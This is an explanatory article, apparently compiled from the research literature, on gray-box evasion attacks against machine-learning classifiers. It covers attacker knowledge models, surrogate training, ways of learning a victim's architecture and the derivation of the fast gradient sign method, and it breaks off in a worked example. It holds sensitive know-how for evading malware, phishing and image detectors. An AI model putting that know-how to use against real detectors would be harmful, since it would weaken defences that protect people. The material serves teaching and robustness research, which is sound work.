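# Gray-box evasion attacks with the fast gradient sign method: what the attacker knows and which inputs it perturbs

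## What is an evasion attack, and what does "targeted" mean?

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, an email or a program file, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The attacker does not change the model; tampering with it or its training data is called a poisoning attack. The altered input is called an adversarial example, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define broadly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as an input designed to force an erroneous output. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or a thousand kinds of object.

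Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable. Around 2013, Biggio's group and Szegedy's group independently worked out how to compute such changes from the mathematics of the model under attack. Szegedy's group also found that changes too small for a person to notice could fool deep networks that classify images.

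### Scores, loss and margin

A neural-network classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, as input. For an image, these are the pixels' brightness values. The network uses them to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit.

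Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a cat logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the classifier predicts "cat".

The loss is a number that measures how badly this output fits a given label. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label. Here the loss is about 0.35 for the label "cat" and about 3.35 for "fox". Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss over the training data is low. An attacker uses the same loss function but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

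To know which way to move it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a list with one entry per feature, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. For a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$, with $g_i$ as the gradient's entry for feature $i$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

If a pixel has a gradient of 0.5, brightening it by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.005, and darkening it by the same amount lowers the loss by roughly 0.005. Each effect is tiny, but an image has many pixels and the effects add up. The approximation gets worse with larger changes because the gradient changes as the image does.

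Whether an attack works depends on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival, although the loss is convenient for computing. The cat photograph has a margin of 1 over "dog" and 3 over "fox". Suppose a perturbation moves the three logits to 2.4, 2.6 and 0. Cat's margin over "dog" is now −0.2, so the prediction changes to "dog". Its margin over "fox" is still 2.4, so an attacker who wanted "fox" has made little progress. Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's problem as making the score of the strongest rival exceed the score of the true class by as much as possible, within a limit on how far the input may move.

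### The perturbation budget

Without such a limit the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a dog. The limit most common in work on images is a cap on the largest change to any single feature, written $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a budget that applies to each pixel separately, with no restriction on how many pixels change. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, all 150,528 values may move at once. (Other researchers cap the number of altered pixels, or the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.)

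Budgets are usually written as fractions of 255, because image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses this budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, reports that comparisons of attacks on general image classifiers commonly use 16/255. That is twice as large, and a success rate means very little unless the budget is given with it.

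The budget stands in for "a person would not notice", but Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance measures human perception perfectly. Outside images, the budget may not make sense at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program's request to the operating system to write a file. That request can't be altered slightly, because replacing it with a request to read a file changes what the program does and may break it. For malware, the constraint that matters is that the altered file still does its damage.

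Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. In their view, the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be as close to the original as possible. Finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification is useful for studying how sensitive a model is.

### The gray-box attack in four steps

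All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires the model's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model. A gray-box attacker knows the architecture of the victim model (the model under attack), its training data, or both, but not its weights. The attacker therefore builds a stand-in model to use in place of the victim.

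1. The attacker gathers what there is to know. The victim's developers may have published its architecture. They may also have trained it partly on public data, which the attacker can download even if the rest is private.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate model. In the version that Biggio and Roli describe, the attacker knows the type of classifier but lacks the original data, and so collects similar data, ideally from the same source. If the victim answers queries, its answers can serve as labels. The surrogate belongs to the attacker, weights included.
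3. The attacker takes unmodified inputs, the source inputs, and perturbs them using the surrogate's gradients. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step.
4. The attacker submits the perturbed inputs to the victim and hopes.

The attacker hopes for transfer, which means that an adversarial example made on the surrogate also fools the victim. Biggio's group reported the first experiment of this kind in 2013. They trained a surrogate of the same type as the victim on different data and found that the attacks transferred with high probability. The attacker does not use the victim in the third step. Mamede and colleagues, for instance, generated their images without any parameters, gradients or predictions from the detector they later tested.

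The procedure has worked on commercial products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions researchers who trained a copy of the model behind the security company Proofpoint's email protection and used what they learned from the copy to get past it. That was a demonstration, and evidence about actual criminals points to cruder methods. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, described in the same taxonomy, investigators identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients.

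### Two meanings of "targeted"

An attacker planning an evasion attack must decide which wrong answers count as a success and which inputs to perturb. Papers have used "targeted" for both choices, which has caused much confusion.

The older usage of "targeted" refers to the input. In the scheme that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006, a targeted attack must get a particular input, or a small set of them, misclassified, while an indiscriminate attack can use any input. In the newer usage, a targeted attack must make the model output one particular wrong class. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out this conflict and offers a plausible reason for it. Network security deals mostly with two-class problems, such as telling intrusions from normal traffic, where there is only one possible wrong answer and the attacker can choose only the input. Image classifiers can have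 thousands of classes, so researchers needed a term for attacks that aim at a specific one.

Biggio and Roli avoid classifying attacks as targeted or indiscriminate by the output they seek, because readers could confuse that with the older sense of the terms. They call the choice of inputs attack specificity, which runs from targeted to indiscriminate, and the choice of wrong answer error specificity, which is either specific (one chosen class) or generic (any class but the true one). Their terms are clearer, but they have not become standard. Even the 2025 taxonomy mixes the two senses. It calls an evasion attack "targeted" when the attacker selects the output class, but uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks aimed at a few particular samples. Many papers add to the confusion by calling the victim the "target model".

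The newer sense of "targeted" is now standard for evasion attacks. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim model outputs the class the attacker chose, called the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. Because "targeted" in this sense doesn't describe which inputs the attacker perturbs, we call that choice "input selection". It is independent of whether the attack is targeted, so there are four combinations.

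| | The attacker needs particular inputs to work | The attacker can use whichever inputs work |
|---|---|---|
| **One chosen wrong class** (targeted) | A man wants a door camera to recognise his own face as that of a certain employee. | An advertiser with a hundred draft emails sends the ones that a mail service files under "personal" instead of "promotions" or "spam". |
| **Any wrong class** (untargeted) | A woman wants a camera to take her face for anybody else's. | A prankster looks through a large photo collection for pictures that a tagging service will mislabel, no matter how. |

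*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, calls the first face-recognition case impersonation and the second dodging. Sharif and colleagues showed that a pair of printed eyeglass frames could achieve either. The right-hand column gets less attention, although the attackers in it have the advantage of being able to discard failed attempts.

With only two classes the rows of the table merge. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reason, which is that lowering the probability of the current class is the same thing as raising the probability of the only other one. The logits show it too. If the classes have logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, and $p$ is the probability of the first, then

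$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_1 - z_2 ,$$

so there is a single margin, and every perturbation pushes it either up or down. Mamede and colleagues work with a margin of this kind for their deepfake detectors, shifted to allow for the threshold at which each detector calls an image fake. At zero or above the verdict is "fake", below zero it is "authentic", and there is no third answer for the attacker to prefer.

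The columns remain distinct. A malware author may need one particular file to pass as harmless, or may need only one of a thousand variants to do so. Carlini and colleagues note that the direction of the error still matters, because getting a harmless program flagged as malware may interest nobody. In a two-class problem, the attacker fixes that direction by choosing only malicious files as starting inputs.

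### Counting successes

The success rate of an attack is the share of perturbed inputs on which it achieves its aim. For a gray-box attack the victim's answers are the ones to count, whatever happened on the surrogate. What to divide by is less obvious. The normal practice is to count only inputs that the victim classified correctly before the attack:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{inputs the victim got right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{inputs the victim got right before the attack}}$$

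For a targeted attack, the numerator counts only the inputs that end up in the target class. Mamede and colleagues use the untargeted form, on the grounds that it separates failures the attack caused from errors the detector was already making. Without that separation, a bad classifier makes an attack look more successful than it is. Carlini and Wagner observe that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest way to attack the other 20% of inputs is to leave them unchanged.

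Suppose a victim model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and after the attack it gets 280 wrong, including the 100 it had wrong before. The attack caused errors on 180 of the 900 images the model had classified correctly, a success rate of 20%. Dividing all the errors by all the images would give 28%, but ten of those percentage points come from errors the model made before the attack.

Papers count successful attacks in different ways. Wang and colleagues divide the number of misclassified adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples, which gives the same result only if the victim classified every original correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) filters its inputs more strictly than usual. Unless otherwise noted, each test uses 500 samples that every surrogate and every victim classified correctly before the attack. This makes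 comparisons between models fairer because all of them get the same inputs, but it also removes inputs that some model already misclassified, which may well be the ones an attacker would pick. Carlini and colleagues add that some papers count any change of answer, even if the original answer was wrong.

Even with an agreed denominator, the success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets per input. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors and perturbed the same 2,000 fake images on each of them, using two attack methods. Averaged over the possible surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% with one method and 19.52% with the other. When they instead counted an image as a success if any surrogate, with either method, produced a version that fooled the victim, the rate rose to 64.48%, even after excluding surrogates that shared the victim's exact architecture or had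 seen all of its fake training images. An attacker could match that figure only by knowing in advance which surrogate suits which image, or by submitting many versions of each image without getting caught.

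## What can a gray-box attacker know?

Attackers range from someone who holds a complete copy of the victim model to someone who knows only what it is for. Vassilev and colleagues divide that range into three. The white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters, which are settings that the developers choose before training. For evasion, the attacker mainly needs the model's parameters (mostly its weights) to compute gradients. Few outsiders know this much, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. The black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and may be able to send inputs to the model and read its replies, but has no other information about how the developers trained it.

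Gray-box attacks cover everything between white-box and black-box, and the taxonomy lists several cases rather than a single definition. The attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or may know both and lack only the training data. Researchers also commonly assume that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the victim's and knows the feature representation, which is the list of measurements that software extracts from each raw input before passing it to the model. Knowing that list matters most in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

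An evasion attacker who lacks only the training data is effectively a white-box attacker. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reviews attacks on brain–computer interfaces and similar systems, and tabulates what each kind of attacker knows. Under "white-box", the table has a dash beside the training data because having it would not change the attack.

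Vassilev and colleagues treat the ability to query the model as a capability, separate from knowledge. Even thousands of queries may not reveal a model's architecture, and an attacker who knows the architecture may be unable to query the model.

### The FAIL model

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) argued that the usual labels were too rigid for realistic attackers. They cited two papers on "black-box" attacks, one in which the attacker knew all the features the model used and another in which the attacker knew only the raw data. They instead described an attacker along four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage (FAIL). Their framework covers poisoning as well as evasion.

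Their example is a commercial malware detector with a public architecture. Its vendor trains it on private data from customers' machines. Some of its features are public, such as the system calls a program makes (its requests to the operating system), and others are undisclosed, such as a reputation score for the file. Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious program past this detector.

The first dimension is the set of features that the attacker can read. The attacker can record the system calls by running the program, but can't read the reputation score. A surrogate trained without the score can only approximate the victim. Sometimes an attacker knows that a feature exists but not its exact value, for instance because the defender rounds values before classification. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies often protect their systems by hiding features rather than algorithms,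 whereas earlier studies of transfer had mostly varied the algorithm.

For the algorithm, they ask whether the attacker knows the type of algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters. The malware author knows the architecture and can build a surrogate to the same design, though its weights will differ. Someone who didn't know the architecture would have to pick another one and hope that the results carried over. (One sentence in the paper attaches "black-box access" to the case in which this information is public, presumably by a slip.)

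Instances are the labelled training examples the attacker has. The detector's own examples are private, so the attacker must gather other programs, both malicious and harmless, and label them, perhaps with a public scanning service such as VirusTotal. This collection may be too small to train a robust classifier, and it may also lack kinds of programs that the detector's data includes. The attacker can then find a weakness that exists only in the surrogate and so overestimate the attack's chance of success.

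Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can change. A malware author can add system calls to a program but cannot remove the ones that do the damage. The author cannot change the reputation score directly, although an attacker can sometimes influence a feature indirectly even when it is secret. Changing one feature can also change another. Suciu and colleagues mention a system that predicts software exploits from Twitter, where posting tweets to shift the word frequencies also raises the tweet count.

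Features the attacker cannot change may cancel out the effect of the attacker's changes to other features. Suppose the detector adds 1 point for a program's system calls to 1.5 points for its reputation and flags any total above zero. The surrogate covers only the system calls. By adding innocent-looking calls, the attacker lowers the system-call score to −0.5, and the surrogate classifies the program as harmless. The detector still adds 1.5 for reputation, which gives a total of 1, and flags the program. To evade it, the attacker would have to lower the system-call score to −1.5 or less, but cannot learn this from the surrogate.

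With photographs, features and leverage rarely limit the attacker, because the features are the pixels, and a person who submits an image file can read and change every one. That leaves the algorithm (the architecture) and the instances (the training data), and definitions of "gray-box" in image research rarely mention anything else. A hidden step that resizes or rounds the image would make the features secret again.

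Suciu and colleagues also used the four dimensions to check whether earlier papers stated the attacker's limits and whether they tested them. Carlini and Wagner, for example, state that their attack needs complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The attack does not need the training instances, and their paper does not discuss feature knowledge. Such gaps matter because when Suciu and colleagues limited the attacker along more of the dimensions, an existing evasion attack transferred less well than earlier work had suggested.

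### Queries, replies and data

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2023 survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers by what each one assumes about the attacker. Two of its four axes describe the attacker's contact with the victim, and the other two describe the attacker's data.

Query access is the ability to try inputs on the victim before submitting the final one. A malware author may have none if the detector runs inside a company that the author cannot reach. At the other extreme, an attacker may have the victim on their own machine, encrypted inside a protected part of the processor. That attacker can query the victim without limit but cannot read its parameters.

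Gray-box attackers also differ in how much detail they get from the victim's replies. The victim may return only the predicted class, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all classes. Many commercial services return a partial list. Clarifai's services, for instance, gave scores for at most 200 classes. Even so, Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for partial lists.

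Data quality means how much the attacker's data overlaps with the victim's training data, in both inputs and labels. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete. It counts as complete if the attacker has either the training set itself or a fresh sample from the same distribution.

Data quantity has two levels, enough to train a useful model and not enough. Suya and colleagues do not specify the threshold, but suggest that an attacker might set it based on how close the surrogate's accuracy is to the victim's.

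Pretrained models complicate the two data axes, because an attacker who downloads one may have no data and still benefit from the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues treat access to pretrained models as a sub-axis. They record such an attacker's data quantity as zero and judge its data quality by the downloaded model's training data. Basic gradient-sign attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), typically use a pretrained surrogate, so they fall under complete overlap and insufficient data.

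A gray-box attacker who trains a surrogate on the victim's own dataset belongs under complete overlap and sufficient data. The attack is interactive if the attacker uses the victim's replies to label data for the surrogate, and non-interactive if the attacker never queries the victim before the final attempt. Knowing the architecture does not change the classification, because the scheme has no axis for it.

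The survey by Suya and colleagues calls all of these attackers "black-box". It uses the term for attackers who have no direct access to the parameters but may have "varying degrees of knowledge" about the architecture, the training data and the training process. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes black-box evasion as an attack without prior knowledge of the architecture or training data. An attacker who knows both but lacks the weights is therefore gray-box in the taxonomy and black-box in the survey. The survey's boundary is a practical one, since an attacker needs the weights to follow the victim's own gradients and must otherwise use a surrogate or queries, whatever else the attacker knows. As a result, much of the evidence on gray-box attacks appears in papers about "black-box transfer".

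The survey also found large gaps in the research. As of 2023, it had found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the victim's. It described this as perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, since anyone can download a large collection of images but few people can sample from a company's private data. Most of the work on surrogates assumed complete overlap, which favours the attacker.

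### When only the defence is secret

In another group of papers, mostly ones that propose defences, a gray-box attacker knows the model's weights but not the defence, which is typically an extra component that cleans or screens each image before classification. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, define a gray-box attacker as one who knows the classifier but not the defence. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, likewise give the attacker full access to the architecture and parameters. In *DAFAR* (2021), the attacker knows the unprotected model but does not know that a defence exists.

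This meaning of "gray-box" is incompatible with the one that requires a surrogate. An attacker who has the weights can run FGSM on the real classifier, but the perturbation may not survive the unknown filter. Without the weights, the attacker must first train a surrogate, and the perturbation may not transfer to the real classifier. A success rate for one attack therefore cannot be used as a success rate for the other, even if both results are labeled "gray-box".

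The purpose of the research probably explains the split. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey that also gives its gray-box attacker the parameters, says that researchers usually choose this setting to evaluate a defence. They naturally want to know what happens once the attacker finds out about the defence. Researchers who study transfer care more about whether the attacker has the weights.

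Some papers acknowledge the conflict. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) states that gray-box attacks "have more than one definition" and describes three that were already in use:

- The attacker knows the architecture, the data and the model's output label for each input, but neither the parameters nor the defence.
- The attacker knows the architecture and the defence strategy, but not the parameters of either.
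- The attacker knows the architecture and the parameters, but not the defence. The paper adopts this definition and calls it a strong setting.

In *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, Sivamani (2019) applies the term "gray-box" to two opposite kinds of attacker. One has the model's architecture and parameters but doesn't know about the defence, and the other knows about the defence but has neither the architecture nor the parameters. Sivamani tests against the first, but concedes that a real attacker probably wouldn't have the parameters.

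Papers that assume the attacker lacks the model's weights differ on what else the attacker knows. The gray-box attacker in the review by Wu and colleagues has at least part of the training data but not the architecture. *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) applies the term both to an attacker with the training data but not the architecture and to one with the architecture but not the parameters. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) gives the attacker more information: the architecture, the training data, public pretrained models and how the defence works, but not a secret key.

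Listing what the attacker knows is safer than relying on a label. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which evaluates a defence based on image compression, lists this for a range of attackers. The strongest knows everything, including the compression settings. An intermediate attacker knows the architecture and the defence, including its settings, but not the weights or the training strategy. The weakest knows only the architecture. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) argued, under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks", that papers used "black box" inconsistently and should specify how much access they allow.

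### What the attacker has to build

Whatever the label, the attacker has to replace each missing piece of knowledge with something collected, trained or guessed.

| Attacker | Architecture | Weights | Training data | What the attacker must build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Nothing |
| "Gray-box" with only the defence secret | Known | Known | Varies | Nothing, or a guess at the defence |
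| Gray-box with architecture and data | Known | Unknown | Known | A surrogate of the same design, trained on the same data |
| Gray-box with architecture only | Known | Unknown | Unknown | A dataset, then a surrogate of the same design |
| Gray-box with data only | Unknown | Unknown | Known | A surrogate of some other design, trained on the same data |
| Black-box with queries | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Gradient estimates from the victim's replies, or a surrogate trained on those replies |
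| Black-box without queries | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A dataset, its labels and a surrogate, unless a pretrained model will do |

The malware author in the FAIL example is a gray-box attacker who knows only the architecture and also lacks the reputation score. Even an attacker with both the architecture and the training data doesn't get a copy of the victim model. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

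An attacker can replace much of this work with queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who must avoid notice or who gets only one attempt cannot use this approach.

### How architectures and datasets become known

Companies rarely publish their weights by accident, but their choice of architecture is harder to hide. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, rely on this in their threat model, which is their statement of what they assume about the attacker. The victim is a chain of models, such as a traffic-monitoring system in which an object detector passes pictures of cars to a licence-plate reader. (Their attack is meant to slow such systems down, not to cause wrong answers.)

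The gray-box attacker in *AESOP* knows how the models connect and can query each one, observing its inputs, outputs and response time. The attacker has no access to the parameters, gradients or training data, and therefore computes perturbations on surrogate models. Only the white-box attacker is defined as having full access to the architectures, but the gray-box attacker gets much of the same information from public specifications, including each model's number of parameters, output format and amount of computation per input.

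Li and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that production systems use widely recognised architectures, and that the choice often leaks in one of three ways. Deployment documentation may name the model. Response times may reveal it, since architectures differ greatly in how much computation they need. Two components of the traffic system, for example, need about 10 billion and 332 billion operations per input. Timing is a rough guide, though, because it also depends on the hardware and on how the system schedules its work. Attackers may also fingerprint the model, which means identifying it from characteristic patterns in its behaviour. Li and colleagues do not measure how often any of these methods succeeds, but they do allow for an imperfect guess by using a medium-sized version of the object detector YOLOv5 as the surrogate for a larger YOLOv5 and for a small model from the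 later YOLOv8 family.

Many organisations fine-tune a public pretrained model, which means they continue its training on their own data. An attacker who identifies this base model can learn its architecture and also download the weights from which the victim's training started. If the organisation deployed the base model unchanged, the attacker has the victim model itself and does not need a surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues warn that reliance on pretrained models makes organisations more vulnerable to attack.

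An attacker can learn about the training data in similar ways. Suya and colleagues mention developers who disclose that they trained on a public dataset, and others who mix public data with private data, so that the attacker's data partly overlaps with the victim's. If the developers disclose nothing, the attacker can try to recover representative training examples from the victim's replies (model inversion) or to copy the victim (model extraction). Both can take many queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needed at least four million for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

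A company with an unusual, unpublished design is harder to study from outside. Li and colleagues concede that their attacker would then have to estimate each component's cost by probing it. If the attacker also had no sufficiently similar surrogate, it would have to work out the perturbation through queries, which Li and colleagues expect to be slower and noisier than transferring one.

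## How does the fast gradient sign method choose a perturbation?

Once the attacker has a surrogate, they can compute its gradients in a few lines of code, but they must then turn a gradient into a perturbation that stays within the budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They wanted to generate adversarial examples for training with little computation and to test a theory about why such examples exist.

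### Deriving the step

An untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss for the true class as far as possible while moving no feature by more than $\varepsilon$. Finding it exactly is hard, because a deep network's loss is a complicated function of its input. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the source input, in which a perturbation changes the loss by $\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$ (with $g_i$ again as the gradient's entry for feature $i$), and maximised that sum. Since the budget applies to each feature separately, the attacker can maximise each product $g_i\delta_i$ separately too. If $g_i$ is positive, the product is largest at $\delta_i = \varepsilon$, and if $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. If $g_i$ is exactly zero, the feature stays where it is. With $y$ for the true class, the result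 is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $\nabla_x L(x,y)$ is the list of the $g_i$ and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. If the approximation were exact, the loss would rise by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, and no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more.

If three pixels have loss gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.001, and the budget is 0.01 per pixel, FGSM brightens the first and third by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01, for a predicted rise in loss of 0.00701. The third pixel contributes almost nothing to that rise but changes as much as the others, because each pixel has its own limit and changing one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. A limit on straight-line distance would make the pixels share one budget, and the best perturbation would then be proportional to the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025),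 in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derive a formula that covers both limits and the range between them.

The attacker runs one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient, both of which any training software already does. The attacker then takes the signs of the gradient, multiplies them by $\varepsilon$, adds the result to the image and clips the image to the valid range. Inkawhich (2018), in the PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation*, does these last steps in three lines of code. Clipping leaves a fully white pixel unchanged even if the formula would brighten it.

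### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. If the attacker moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though the budget $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

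For instance, let every weight have a magnitude of 0.01 and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.007. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so the attacker can raise the score by about 0.05. A colour image with 150,528 values allows a rise of about 10.5, which would overturn almost any margin. Random changes of the same size do far less, because most of them cancel out. If the attacker chose each of the 150,528 signs by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by about 0.03. (The comparison between image sizes assumes that the weights don't shrink as the number of features grows.)

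Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas researchers before 2014 had suspected extreme non-linearity. Designers favour components that behave linearly over much of their range because they make a network easier to train. A common example is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a network behaves roughly like a linear model near a given input, a perturbation computed for a linear model should fool it too.

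They checked this by moving one image of a handwritten 4 progressively further along its FGSM direction. The logits changed almost linearly, with occasional bends, and the model misclassified the image over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Adversarial examples evidently filled a broad region in that direction rather than occurring at rare, isolated points.

### Results from 2014 and 2016

The following results are all white-box, because the gradient came from the model under attack. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values from 0 to 1. A shallow softmax classifier, a linear model with one score per digit, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images. A maxout network, a deeper model built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those errors.

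A radial basis function network is markedly non-linear and gives confident answers only near typical examples of a class. It still misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Linearity therefore seems to explain the confidence of the errors better than it explains the errors themselves.

The MNIST budget was large, eight times the 8/255 common in recent work on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits. Smaller budgets reduce accuracy much less on this dataset. In Inkawhich's tutorial, a small convolutional network's accuracy falls from 98.7% on unmodified digits to 96.3% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 77.9% at 0.15 and 32.5% at 0.25.

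The best-known example in the 2014 paper uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which is about the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person. Because this is one example, it gives little evidence of how often the attack works.

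In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM against Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The error rate on perturbed images was between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In one of their comparisons, an undefended network correctly classified 76.8% of unmodified images, 40.7% of images perturbed with a budget of 2/255, and 36.7% with a budget of 16/255.

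Even the smallest of these budgets nearly halved the accuracy, whereas a budget six times as large barely affected the MNIST network. The linear theory predicts a larger effect on the photographs because they have roughly two hundred times as many features, although a thousand classes are also easier to confuse than ten. The theory fits less well with the effect of larger budgets. Raising the budget eightfold, from 2/255 to 16/255, lowered the accuracy by only four more percentage points, but on a truly linear model the margin would have kept falling in proportion to $\varepsilon$. This plateau suggests that the gradient at the original image is a good guide only for small perturbations.

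### Aiming at a chosen class

A targeted attacker has picked a class $t$ and wants the model to output it. The formula becomes

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big).$$

In the targeted form, the loss measures how badly the output fits the target class $t$ instead of the true class, and a minus sign replaces the untargeted form's plus sign because the attacker wants to lower that loss. With cross-entropy, lowering the loss for $t$ means raising the probability of $t$.

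A targeted attack needs both the target's label and a minus sign. Using the target's label with a plus sign pushes the image away from the target class, while using the true label with a minus sign makes the model more confident in the right answer.

Writing the gradients out in terms of the logits shows what each step pursues. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $z_k$ its logit, then for softmax and cross-entropy

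$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big), \qquad -\nabla_x L(x,t) = \sum_{k \ne t} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_k\big).$$

The untargeted step raises every other class relative to the true class, weighting each by its current probability, so a class at 38% influences the direction far more than one at 1%. The targeted step raises a single class relative to all the others. Since the true class usually has most of the probability, this step mostly raises the target relative to the true class.

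In MathWorks' *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification*, an untargeted FGSM step with a budget of 1/255 made the classifier label a golden retriever as a Labrador retriever. A targeted attack made it label the same dog as a great white shark, using a budget of 5/255 and 25 small steps.

### An example with three classes

A small linear classifier makes it possible to follow both kinds of step by hand. It has four features and three classes, with these weights:

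$$A = (2, 1, 0, -1), \quad B = (1, 2, -1, 0), \quad C = (-1, 0, 2, 1).$$

The source input is $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1)$. The score for A is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.5. B scores 1.2 and C scores −0.1, so the classifier correctly predicts A. Softmax gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.515, 0.381 and 0.104.

For the untargeted step, the gradient of the loss for A is 0.381 × (B − A) + 0.104 × (C − A). The weight differences are B − A = (−1, 1, −1, 1) and C − A = (−3, −1, 2, 2), so the gradient is about (−0.69, 0.28, −0.17, 0.59) and its signs are (−, +, −, +). The two differences have opposite signs on the second and third features, where the gradient takes the sign of B − A because B has the higher probability. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class at once.

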